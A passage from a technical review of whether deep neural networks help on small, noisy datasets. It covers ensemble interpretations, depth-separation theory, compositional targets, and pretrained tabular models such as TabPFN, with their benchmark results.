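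The forest was more accurate than the plain network on 72 of the 116 datasets. Across all 116, it beat the plain network by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the network with dropout by 1.5, and both gaps were statistically significant. The difference between the two networks was under one point and not significant. The abstract's phrase "superior classification accuracy" therefore overstates the result, and the introduction's claim that the networks were on par with a forest is closer.

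The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data, yet it typically came within a few points of the forest, one of the best general-purpose classifiers, rather than collapsing as the capacity argument suggests it might. On one dataset, monks-2, it scored 90.3% against the forest's 62.9%, while always guessing the more common class would have scored 65.0%. Monks-2 is an artificial dataset whose labels follow a logical rule, though, so this result is little evidence about how the network handles noise. The gap between network and forest tended to be smallest on datasets with low irreducible error, and dropout helped most where the forest scored between 75% and 85%. Both patterns suggest that noise hurt the unregularised network.

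### A network as an ensemble

Olson and colleagues explain the result by comparing a network to a forest. Each tree in a forest overfits, but the trees make different mistakes, and averaging cancels many of them. A network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, so one can split that sum into several smaller sums and treat each as a sub-network. They looked for a split that met three conditions:

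- The sub-networks add up exactly to the full network.
- Each uses at most half of the last layer's units, chosen at random.
- Each classifies every training example correctly.

A linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear conditions at once, searched for suitable weights.

They illustrated this with the simulated circle described earlier, using 400 training points on an even grid. The lowest achievable error is 13.9%, not the 10% they give, so no classifier can expect to score above 86.1%. The ten-layer network scored 85% and a random forest 84%, although both had fitted every noisy label. The network was therefore about one point below the best possible accuracy, not five points below as the paper's figure implies.

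| Classifier on the circle data | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|
| Copy the label of the nearest training point (calculated) | about 76% |
| Always answer "negative" (calculated) | 79% |
| The eight sub-networks, separately | 79% to 82% |
| Random forest | 84% |
| Full ten-layer network | 85% |
| Best possible rule (calculated) | 86.1% |

Copying the label of the nearest training point also fits the training data perfectly, but each stray positive point then makes predictions wrong throughout the area around it. In the network, stray points affected only small neighbourhoods. Individually, the eight sub-networks were barely better than always giving the same answer, but their sum was nearly optimal. The average correlation between their errors was 60%, low enough for some of the mistakes to cancel.

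The explanation fits the real datasets less consistently. Olson and colleagues split networks into ten parts on two-class datasets with at least 500 observations. On a set of tic-tac-toe positions, where the correlation between errors was about 0.25, the whole network beat its best part. On Australian credit data, the best part beat the whole network by about 6%, so summing the parts did not help.

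A later theorem suggests that this mechanism has more to do with width than depth. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies models whose hidden weights stay random while training adjusts the output weights. When these models have more parameters than training examples, the average of many of them behaves almost exactly like one wider model with the same total number of parameters. Splitting a network's last layer into sub-networks may therefore be another way to describe the benefit of a wide last layer.

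### The missing shallow network

The main objection to the study is that its accuracy comparison includes no shallow network, so it can show that ten layers are tolerable on small, noisy datasets but not that they beat one. Olson and colleagues note that a single hidden layer with a few units can represent the circle. They report that the search for sub-networks often failed in networks with few hidden layers, but that doesn't mean those networks predicted worse. They also say in a footnote that they are not arguing that one should always use a very deep network.

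Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, came closer to the missing comparison. They used 90 of the same datasets, with a median of 583 samples, and used validation data to choose from one to five hidden layers of 512 units. The networks' average accuracy was 80.9% or 81.0%, depending on the starting weights, and a random forest averaged 81.6%. A kernel method that imitates an infinitely wide network, also with one to five layers, averaged 82.0%. Arora and colleagues attribute its lead to lower variance, since a kernel has no random starting weights. They don't report accuracy by depth, so these figures don't show the effect of each extra layer.

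Depth did make a difference on images. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy for the convolutional version of the kernel at two depths and for a trained residual network.

| Training images | Kernel, 5 layers | Kernel, 14 layers | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| 80 | 24.8% | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| 320 | 35.3% | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| 1,280 | 47.2% | 48.9% | 49.1% |

The deepest kernel had the highest average at every sample size. With ten images, its lead of 0.3 points was small compared with the standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeats, but the lead grew with more data. Nichani and colleagues found that kernels of this family get worse beyond a critical depth, so 14 layers may be below that depth.

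Zhang and colleagues also compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The one with three hidden layers of 512 units scored 52.4%, and the one with a single such layer scored 50.5%. The deeper network had about 40% more parameters. This result slightly favours depth, but only on images and with 50,000 clean training labels.

### Depth with small weights

If small weights keep a large network from overfitting, it makes sense to ask how depth matters when training limits the weights. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) compared networks of unlimited width with one and two hidden layers, which they call depth 2 and depth 3 because they count the output layer. They define a function's complexity at a given depth as the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce it, divided by the depth.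 Training balances error on the examples against this complexity, as weight decay does.

They proved that some functions are far harder to learn with one hidden layer. Their example takes two lists of d numbers, each scaled to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the scaled result through a sawtooth wave with 3d teeth. Above some number of inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. With two hidden layers the number is at most of the order of

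d¹⁵ × log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the allowed squared error and δ the allowed probability of failure.

The proof compares two functions that fit the data. To represent the true function, a network with one hidden layer needs weights whose total size grows exponentially with d. It can always fit all the examples with some other function using much smaller weights, whose total size grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. Training that favours small weights therefore produces a wrong function until the sample is exponentially large, even with the best possible choice of penalty. A network with two hidden layers can closely approximate the true function with modest weights, so favouring small weights helps it learn that function.

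No function is easy to learn with one hidden layer but exponentially hard with two. If one layer needs m examples, the number two layers need grows at most roughly as m⁶. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the capacity argument, because it limits how many extra examples an unnecessary layer can require when training controls the weights.

The theorem does not settle what to do with 300 examples. If d is 5 (ten inputs), d¹⁵ is about 30 billion, and allowing a squared error of 0.1 raises the bound to 3 trillion examples before any constant. In the reverse direction, if one layer can learn a function from 300 examples, two layers are guaranteed to learn it only with 300⁶, or roughly 700 trillion. Parkinson and colleagues expect the true requirements to be smaller. But the theorem would still hold if the second layer doubled the number of examples needed, which would be a serious problem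 for someone who has only 300.

The theorems also assume noise-free labels, meaning each outcome exactly equals the target function. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the shallow network's squared error is proven to be at least 0.0001. That bound is loose, but an error that small would be undetectable with a noise variance of 0.1. The target functions oscillate faster as inputs are added, which few practical relationships do. The analysis also does not address whether gradient descent finds the required weights.

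The weight penalty also has to be well chosen. The two-layer result takes the network with the smallest weights among those with training error below a threshold, which is set from the desired accuracy. With noisy labels, a sensible threshold would depend on the noise variance, which the analyst doesn't know. The network fits the noise if the threshold is too low and misses the signal if it is too high. The analyst could choose the penalty using held-out cases, but with 60 of them, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five percentage points, which can easily hide the difference between a good penalty and a poor one.

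### Networks trained from scratch since 2025

Recent experiments on small samples partly support large networks, but few isolate the effect of depth. On tabular data, *MultiTab* (2025) found that high-capacity networks stayed competitive when examples were few, although most methods were statistically tied. On images, however, *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) found that networks with fewer parameters often did slightly better when the sample was small.

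*Less is More* (2025) separates added parameters from added computation. It trained a tiny network that applies the same layers to its own output many times, on puzzles with few training examples. Adding layers made predictions on new puzzles worse through overfitting. Going from four layers to two, while repeating them more often to keep total computation about the same, raised the share of hard Sudoku puzzles solved from 79.5% to 87.4% and halved the parameter count. The harm evidently came from the extra trainable layers rather than from the long chain of computation. However, each Sudoku has a single correct solution, so the test involved no noise.

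*Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression* (2026) deals with speckle, the grainy multiplicative noise found in radar images. It varied the number of layers at a fixed width of 50 units and averaged the results over repeated simulations. Depth mattered most with the fewest examples, where it is also hardest to choose from the data, and the differences shrank as the sample grew. At 4,000 examples all depths behaved alike, with test error lowest after 10 to 20 passes through the data and slightly higher after that.

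Other recent work changes how networks are trained. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) tested a narrow network with two trained layers on only 200 simulated examples with a weak signal. Repeatedly flipping a new random tenth of the labels during training made the network learn more of the signal, memorise less of the noise and predict better than ordinary gradient descent. The result matched the paper's theory for a shallower network, so it doesn't show that the extra layer helped. *AdaCap* (2025) tested 85 regression datasets and describes neural networks as most brittle when samples are small. Its method combines a penalised output layer with a loss based on shuffled labels, and the gains were largest for residual networks trained on few examples.

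## The case that depth pays when the target is built from simpler functions

Some researchers think the best depth depends mainly on the target, rather than on the sample size, noise and training discussed so far. The target is the function that links the inputs to the predictable part of the outcome. If it consists of simple functions that feed into one another, a network whose layers mirror that arrangement can in principle learn it from far fewer examples than a shallow one. Otherwise, the extra layers don't provide this advantage.

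### Functions of functions

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, illustrate the idea with a function of eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈)))

Four functions each combine a pair of inputs, two more each combine a pair of those results, and h₃ turns the last pair into the outcome. These seven functions form a binary tree, and each takes two inputs. Targets of this kind are called compositional.

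If each input can take ten values, a lookup table for an arbitrary function of eight inputs has 100 million entries. The tree needs only seven tables of 100 entries each, 700 in all.

Poggio and colleagues prove a similar contrast for networks. To approximate any function of n variables with m bounded derivatives to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units. If the target has a tree structure, a deep network with the same structure needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 units for arbitrary functions against 70 for those with the tree structure. They argue that a single layer has no general way to exploit a tree, but the proofs they cite of this failure cover only particular functions.

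Some compositions gain nothing from depth. Sums and products of eight numbers can both be computed in pairs, but only the product benefits from depth, because one layer can already add all eight numbers. Any function can also be written as a long enough chain of elementary steps, so the claim that depth helps with compositions is informative only when the pieces are few and smooth and each takes few inputs.

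### A test with noise and equal parameter counts

Poggio and colleagues tested this on a function of eight inputs, built as a tree from a square, a cube and a square root. They added Gaussian noise and drew 2,000 training examples. They compared a network with a single hidden layer to one with the same number of parameters and three layers wired like the tree, trying 200 random training settings for each.

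With the settings that gave the lowest training error, both networks seemed to overfit. With those that gave the lowest validation error, the tree network apparently overfit noticeably less, but the shallow one did not. The caption reporting these results is garbled, so this is only its most likely reading. The caption also doesn't give the noise variance.

The result is still relevant to small datasets, because in Yang and He's bounds a deeper network has more sampling error than a shallower one with the same number of parameters. Any advantage of the tree network has to outweigh that extra error. But the comparison favored depth, because the tree network's connections matched the structure of the target.

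Two further tests, with 60,000 noise-free examples, show how much the wiring mattered. In one, Poggio and colleagues shuffled the order of the eight inputs in the same way for every example. The shallow network did as well as before, but the tree network lost its advantage. Eight inputs can be assigned to such a tree in 315 ways, and after the shuffle the tree network's wiring no longer matched the target's. In the other, the target was a weighted sum of 100 units, which is itself a network with one hidden layer, and the tree network did worse than the shallow one.

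Poggio and colleagues found something similar on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Five-layer networks whose units each took input from a small patch clearly beat fully connected networks with two and five layers. This held even when the filters did not share weights across positions, so they attribute the advantage to the patches.

The columns of a patient record don't form natural patches, so nobody knows which ones to pair. A fully connected network avoids the choice because it contains every possible wiring, but it has to estimate all its parameters rather than the few the right tree would need. Poggio and colleagues suggest that a constraint favouring sparse connections could reduce this burden.

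They also admit that it is unclear why practical problems should be compositional. They conjecture that the wiring of the human cortex shapes language and the questions people ask about images. That conjecture gives little reason to expect compositional structure in hospital or economic data.

### Error rates with noisy outcomes

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out how quickly the error can fall as the sample grows when each outcome is the target's value plus normal noise with variance 1. ReLU, the usual activation function, is zero for negative inputs.

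Let β be the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. For an arbitrary target with d inputs, the best achievable squared error above the irreducible part is of the order of

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where n is the number of examples. If the target is a composition of functions that each take at most t variables and have smoothness β of at least 1, the order becomes

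n^(−2β/(2β + t))

The exponent no longer depends on the number of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber proved that suitably chosen deep networks reach the second rate up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can achieve a better rate across all such targets.

For the eight-input tree with twice-differentiable pieces, β = 2, d = 8 and t = 2, so the exponents are −1/3 and −2/3. Without constants and logarithms, the errors are:

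| Examples | Arbitrary target | Tree of two-input functions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A method that exploits the target's structure learns from 1,000 examples what would otherwise take a million. This is the strongest statistical argument for depth on small, noisy datasets because it accounts for noise in the data.

The simpler functions must be smooth, because roughness compounds from one level to the next. If every function in the tree has a smoothness of only 1/2, as the square root does at zero, the effective smoothness of the lowest level is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The error at 1,000 examples is then about 0.46, compared with 0.01 for the same tree with smoother functions.

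### What the theorem needs at 1,000 examples

The error of 0.01 leaves out the proven bound's factor of log³ n, which is about 330 for 1,000 examples. Including it raises the error to 3.3, more than three times the noise variance. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof.

The theorem also sets a minimum depth, which is about 90 hidden layers for this tree and 1,000 examples. The number of non-zero parameters should be on the order of 70. A network needs at least one non-zero weight per layer to pass a signal through, so the constants omitted from the figure of 70 must be large. Schmidt-Hieber warns that large constants may spoil the results for small samples. The right number of non-zero parameters also depends on β and t, which an analyst would not know.

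He proved that deep networks beat wavelet estimators, which add up small waves from a fixed library, but he didn't prove that they beat shallow networks. In his example, the target is h(x₁ + … + x_d), and a higher dimension d makes the wavelet estimators converge more slowly but not the network. This example doesn't show that deep networks beat shallow ones, because one hidden layer is enough for this target. Every unit can compute the same sum of the inputs, and the output layer can combine the units to approximate any continuous function of that sum.

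Han, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Depth Selection for Deep ReLU Nets in Feature Extraction and Generalization*, make that comparison for radial functions, which depend only on the distance from a central point. To match the error rate of a deep network on m examples, a network with one hidden layer needs at least m^((d−1)/(2r+1)) units, where d is the number of inputs and r is the smoothness of the function. With eight inputs, a smoothness of 2 and 1,000 examples, that is about 16,000 units. Their theory favours the shallowest deep network that reaches this rate, because many depths above a minimum reach it and the error bound grows with the square of the depth.

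Both theorems concern a network that fits the training data best, or nearly best, among all those allowed, and gradient descent may not find such a network.

### What gradient descent can find

Proofs that a deep network can represent a function compactly are older and stronger than proofs that training will find that representation. For example, two units can compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Chaining ten copies, so that each takes the previous one's output as its input, produces a sawtooth with 512 teeth from 20 units in ten layers. A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every bend in the sawtooth, or at least 1,023 units.

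*From Approximation to Emergence* credits the general theorem to Telgarsky, but notes that it doesn't show that practical tasks have this form or that training will find the compact version. The same limits apply to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), which proved the first exponential gap between two fixed depths where the shallower network has two hidden layers. For a decade before that, such gaps were known only between one and two hidden layers, or when depth grew with the problem.

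Work on what networks can learn, rather than what they can represent, is more recent. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studied targets that a network can learn in stages. In its main example, the target takes d normally distributed inputs and forms √d different weighted sums of them. It then applies the same cubic polynomial to each sum, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

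With 100 inputs there are ten weighted sums, so learning them means estimating 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights, which takes on the order of 1,000 examples. This reduces the problem from 100 dimensions to ten, and a cubic function of ten variables has on the order of 10³ = 1,000 coefficients. Once a network has learned that function, only a curve in one variable remains, which takes few examples. A network with one hidden layer can learn the weighted sums, but it has no further layer in which to compute the value of the cubic function.

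| Method, with 100 inputs | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | No better than chance | Quadratic approximation | Cubic approximation |
| One hidden layer | Cubic approximation in the ten sums | No further gain | Sixth-degree approximation |
| Two hidden layers | The whole function | The whole function | The whole function |

These are orders of magnitude for large d, not forecasts for a particular dataset. The labels were noise-free, and the proof assumes the layers are trained one at a time on fresh examples, with the gradient for the second hidden layer rescaled. Without that rescaling, this layer needs on the order of d³ examples instead of d^1.5, or a million instead of 1,000 when d = 100. The shallow network needs as many for its next improvement, so in this analysis the benefit of depth depends on the rescaling.

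Dandi and colleagues also ran simulations with ordinary training, dropping most of the restrictions. A network with two hidden layers, trained one layer at a time, still reached a lower error than one hidden layer could. Training all layers together appeared to work through the same mechanism.

The proof also requires that a crude approximation of the target predicts the outcome to some extent, because this guides what the early layers learn. An outcome equal to the sign of the product of three hidden features fails this condition, because no single feature helps predict it on its own. Dandi and colleagues expect that training repeatedly on the same examples would relax the requirement.

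They also identify a large class of structured targets that don't need depth. If the outcome depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs, a network with one hidden layer can learn it efficiently, however complicated the function of those sums. Many medical risk scores have this form, converting a single weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability.

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder target, a quadratic function of features that are themselves quadratic functions of all the inputs. Kernel methods respond only to the polynomial's overall degree, which is four, so they need on the order of d⁴ examples, where d is the number of inputs. A method that recovers the features first needs about d² times the number of features. With 100 inputs and ten features, that is about 100 million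 examples for kernel methods and 100,000 for the method that recovers the features.

The ratio is impressive, but 100,000 noise-free examples is far more than a small dataset holds. Each feature draws on all 100 inputs and so has about 5,000 coefficients. In the tree of Poggio and colleagues, each function takes only two inputs, which is much of the reason the required sample stays small. The result of Tabanelli and colleagues also depends on an unproven conjecture about one step, and their method estimates each layer directly instead of using gradient descent. In their simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error did start to fall near the predicted sample size.

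Little of this theory covers networks as deep as ten layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes that proofs that depth gives a training advantage compare only one hidden layer with two, and that results for general depth are scarce. Parkinson and colleagues' theorem about networks with small weights also goes no further than two hidden layers. The theory therefore gives almost no guidance to an analyst choosing between two layers and five.

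### Choosing the depth by experiment

Han and colleagues trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 2,000 noisy examples of a radial function of two inputs, sin(u)/u with u = x₁² + x₂². This function is compositional because a network can compute u first and then a curve in u. The noise was normal, with a stated variance of 0.1. For each depth, they kept the best width and learning rate and averaged the results of ten repeats.

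They also ran a noise-free version on 900 examples from a published formula for earthquake intensity, which depends on magnitude and distance. The table gives the mean squared test errors.

| Hidden layers | Noisy radial target | Noise-free earthquake formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0923 | 0.0578 |
| 2 | 0.0712 | 0.0312 |
| 3 | 0.0705 | 0.0049 |
| 4 | 0.0694 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 0.0718 | 0.0074 |
| 6 | 0.1265 | 0.1684 |

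Four layers did best on both the noise-free and the noisy data. On the noisy data, however, the errors for two to five layers differ by only 0.0024, so the clear findings are that one layer did worse than two and that six did much worse than five. Error also rises at six layers on the noise-free data, so noise isn't needed to explain the rise. Han and colleagues attribute the decline at large depths to the difficulty of training and found that deeper networks gave less stable results.

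A more basic problem is that the figures in the noisy column are inconsistent with the stated set-up. Across the range of inputs, the target's variance is only about 0.01, a tenth of the noise variance, so even a perfect model could explain only about 9% of the variation in the outcomes. If Han and colleagues scored predictions against noisy outcomes, the average error could not fall much below 0.1, yet five of the six figures do. If they scored against the true function, every network did several times worse than a constant guess. The reported R² is negative at every depth, which would also mean that the networks predicted worse than guessing the average outcome. The noisy column is therefore weak evidence that four layers are best under noise.

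The last test used real reports of how strongly people felt an earthquake. Han and colleagues trained on 500 reports and tested on 108, using the coordinates to predict one of five intensity levels. Networks with one, three, five and seven hidden layers classified 57.4%, 60.1%, 66.7% and 62.0% of the test reports correctly. A support vector machine scored 63.0% and a random forest 58.3%.

The five-layer network classified four more of the 108 reports correctly than the support vector machine did, and ten more than the one-layer network. Each score has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the first gap could easily be chance, and the second is only suggestive.

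Shaking weakens with distance from the epicentre, so there was good reason to expect a compositional target here. The coordinates determine the distance, and the distance largely determines the intensity. But an analyst who knows this can calculate the distance and use it as an input, which leaves the extra layers much less to learn. Depth can help most when the target has such a structure and nobody knows what it is, but then the network has to learn that structure from the same few noisy examples.

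## The case for deep networks pretrained on other data

Advocates of pretraining argue that training from scratch is the wrong way to test a deep network. A network trained from scratch on 300 patient records has to learn from them what relationships between columns usually look like, how smooth they tend to be, and how much weight to give a few odd cases. A pretrained network already has this general knowledge, so it only needs the 300 records to identify the particular relationship in them. The most successful pretrained models for tabular data are prior-fitted networks.

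### How a prior-fitted network works

The best-known prior-fitted networks are the TabPFN family from the company Prior Labs. Their training data are mostly artificial. A program invents datasets by the million, and the network learns to make predictions on all of them. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe such a program for a model of their own, which builds on an open model called TabICLv2. For each dataset, the program works through four steps:

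1. It draws the number of rows and columns, the mix of numbers and categories, and the type of outcome.
2. It draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each point in the graph computes a random function of the points that feed into it.
3. It turns some of the points into input columns and one into the outcome, and leaves the rest out of the table.
4. It discards the dataset if the inputs carry too little information about the outcome.

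The table leaves out part of the graph, so the outcome can depend on factors missing from the inputs, as it does in real data.

The network then receives an invented dataset with some of the outcomes removed and predicts the missing ones. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Cheng and colleagues describe a schedule of 550,000 training steps with 64 datasets each, or about 35 million datasets, most of them with 1,024 rows.

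After this training, the weights stay fixed. An analyst gives the network the labelled and new rows of a real table together, and it predicts the labels of the new rows in a single pass. This is in-context learning, because the labelled rows serve only as input.

The network is a transformer, so its layers use attention. Each layer updates the network's internal description of a row by adding a weighted average of other rows' descriptions, with larger weights for rows the network treats as relevant. TabPFN-3, the version from May 2026, also ends with attention. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Depth Help?* that its classifier compares a new row's final description with those of the labelled rows and combines their labels in a weighted vote. This resembles a kernel method, except that the network learned its measure of similarity from millions of other datasets and adapts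 it to the table at hand.

### Why outside data lower the variance

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. Consider all the invented datasets that happen to contain the same labelled rows D and the same new row x. If the outcome is "yes" in 70% of them, the average loss is lowest when the network answers 70%. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict

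p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, f) · p(f | D)

where the sum runs over all functions f that the program can generate, and p(f | D) is the probability of each one given the labelled rows. Statisticians call this Bayesian prediction. The distribution of functions before any data arrive is the prior, which gives the networks their name. Real networks only approximate the formula.

An average over all plausible functions changes less from sample to sample than the single function that ordinary training returns. The pretrained weights also do not depend on the new sample, no matter how many there are. TabPFN-3.5, from September 2026, has 220 million parameters. On a dataset with 601 rows, that is about 366,000 parameters per row, compared with 154 per row for the ten-layer networks of Olson and colleagues.

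An invented example shows the size of the effect. The task is to estimate an average outcome from four noisy measurements. Across the artificial datasets, the true average has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 4. The sample mean has no bias and a variance of 4/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1. A network trained on many such datasets would learn to halve the sample mean, because this gives the lowest average error. Halving cuts the variance to 0.25 and adds an average squared bias of 0.25, so the expected squared error falls to 0.5.

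| Situation | Sample mean | Rule learned from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 measurements | 1 | 0.5 |
| 400 measurements | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 4 measurements, true average of 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

Outside knowledge halves the error with four measurements but barely reduces it with 400. In the last row, the real dataset is unlike most of the artificial ones, and the learned rule does much worse than the sample mean. The benefit therefore depends on how well the prior matches the real data.

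That match is doubtful for noisy data. The program's fourth step removes datasets with weak signals, and Cheng and colleagues warn that many real datasets resemble the ones it removes. In the example, a network trained only on strong signals would shrink its estimates too little when the signal is weak. Cheng and colleagues also note that wrong labels in the rows an analyst supplies can degrade the predictions without warning.

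### Layers and size limits

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives the depth and recommended size limits for the first three generations, and Gong and colleagues give the depth of TabPFN-3.

| Model | Transformer layers | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, first version | 8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 12 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 18 for regression, 24 for classification | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 24 in its main part | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

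A transformer layer combines several operations, including a small fully connected network, so a model with 24 of them has more than 24 hidden layers in the sense used so far.

For TabPFN-2.6, Prior Labs recommends the same limits as for 2.5, although *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's report on its latest model, lists 100,000 rows for both versions. The new model accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs attributes the model's gains to new ways of encoding each cell, a better prior, joint training on classification and regression, and a doubling of the network's width from 512 to 1,024, and does not list extra layers among the causes. TabICLv2 has 12 layers in its main part.

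All of these are upper limits, and a dataset of a few hundred rows fits easily into any of the models.

### Trees against networks on tables

Before pretraining, the leading methods for tables were tree ensembles, especially boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on datasets of around 10,000 rows. They found that the trees performed better even when the networks had a large tuning budget. They attributed part of the gap to the networks being more sensitive to uninformative columns and tending to smooth over abrupt jumps in the target.

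Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, doubted whether such benchmarks were sound. They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Only 12 of the 47 datasets they counted in the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues met their criteria. One criterion excludes artificial data whose outcomes come from a fixed formula, which would rule out the monks-2 dataset on which the ten-layer networks of Olson and colleagues did so well. Another requires between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The 51 datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows in total, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

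Erickson and colleagues compared 16 models: six tree-based methods, five networks trained from scratch, three pretrained networks and two simple baselines. They ran most models with the default settings and with 200 random alternatives. They evaluated every setting with eight-fold cross-validation, which trains eight copies of the model, each on seven eighths of the data, and tests each copy on the remaining eighth. They split datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows into training and test data in 30 different ways, because chance affects results more in small samples.

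When each model used only its best single setting, CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came first. When each model could average several of its settings, the top three were TabM, a network; LightGBM, another boosted-tree method; and RealMLP, also a network. Networks trained from scratch had therefore caught up with trees, but only with a lot of computation and with averaging, which lowers variance. Erickson and colleagues also simulated an ensemble across all model families, which beat every individual model, and they consider the choice between trees and networks a false one.

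The pretrained models could not handle every dataset, so Erickson and colleagues ranked them separately on the datasets they could handle. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, TabPFN v2 ranked first by a large margin.

### The leaderboard since 2025

Pretrained models now lead TabArena, a running leaderboard, by a wide margin. TabArena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of comparisons. A random forest with default settings is set at 1,000 points. The table shows selected scores for October 2026 from Cheng and colleagues. The last column converts each model's gap to RealMLP, the best network trained from scratch, into an expected share of wins against it.

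| Method | Kind | Elo | Expected wins against RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 94% |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,948 | 94% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 90% |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,781 | 85% |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1,626 | 70% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Pretrained | 1,577 | 64% |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1,561 | 62% |
| TabPFN-2.5, further trained on real tables | Pretrained | 1,499 | 53% |
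| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | Network from scratch | 1,476 | – |
| TabM, tuned and averaged | Network from scratch | 1,422 | 42% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 41% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 39% |

All the pretrained models in the table ran with default settings, while the networks and trees below them were tuned on each dataset. Running with defaults is an advantage on small data, where tuning relies on a few noisy validation cases and can easily pick a poor setting.

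Progress has been fast. TabPFN-2.5 led the leaderboard in November 2025, but a year later its descendants and rivals were far ahead of it. Kong and Das (2026) announced Google's entry in June in *Introducing TabFM*. The top model comes from NVIDIA, though the order at the top is uncertain because Kumo-Tabular's rating has an error margin of more than 100 points.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that wins 94% of comparisons may do so by small margins. TabArena also measures the share of a model's error that the best method on each dataset would remove. That share averages 4% for Kumo-Tabular, 15% for RealMLP and 17% for LightGBM. The pretrained models therefore lead consistently, but on a typical dataset they reduce the error by a modest fraction.

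### Smaller datasets and data that shift

TabArena leaves out conditions that many analysts face. It has no datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. It also excludes data that shift over time and grouped data, such as patients from several hospitals, where the model has to work at a new one. Its test rows always come at random from the same pool as the training rows (the IID setting).

Several of TabArena's maintainers set out to fill these gaps with BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows, introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). For data that shift over time, models train on earlier rows and predict later ones. For grouped data, they predict rows from entire groups held out of training.

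The study compared three pretrained models with eight others, and the pretrained models did best on IID data and on datasets with up to 10,000 rows, including those with 100 to 1,000. They were significantly better than all the others on half of the 142 datasets and tied with the best on another 20%. They did worse on large datasets and on grouped data.

At first, they also appeared to do worse on data that shift over time, but 57% of those datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers accounted for size, shift over time no longer had a significant effect, but large size and grouping still did. Grouping is the more worrying of the two for someone who has a few hundred patients from three hospitals and wants predictions for a fourth.

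Newer models have narrowed that gap. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its model matches the best tuned methods on grouped and time-ordered datasets with up to 100,000 rows. However, for some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs let its models see which group each row belonged to, which differs from the benchmark's usual procedure. The overall lead is also smaller on BeyondArena than on TabArena. In the October 2026 scores, Kumo-Tabular leads RealMLP by 204 points on BeyondArena, which implies that it would win 76% of comparisons, compared with 94% on TabArena.

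Datasets with fewer than 100 training rows are still outside both benchmarks.

### Who runs the tests

Many of these results come from the models' own developers. *TabPFN-3.5* ranks its model first on TabArena. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that every size of the company's model scores more than 300 Elo points above the strongest tuned networks and trees. The benchmarks are not fully independent either. Some of TabArena's creators also worked on TabPFN v2, TabICL or RealMLP, and some of BeyondArena's are affiliated with Prior Labs. Both benchmark papers disclose these interests.

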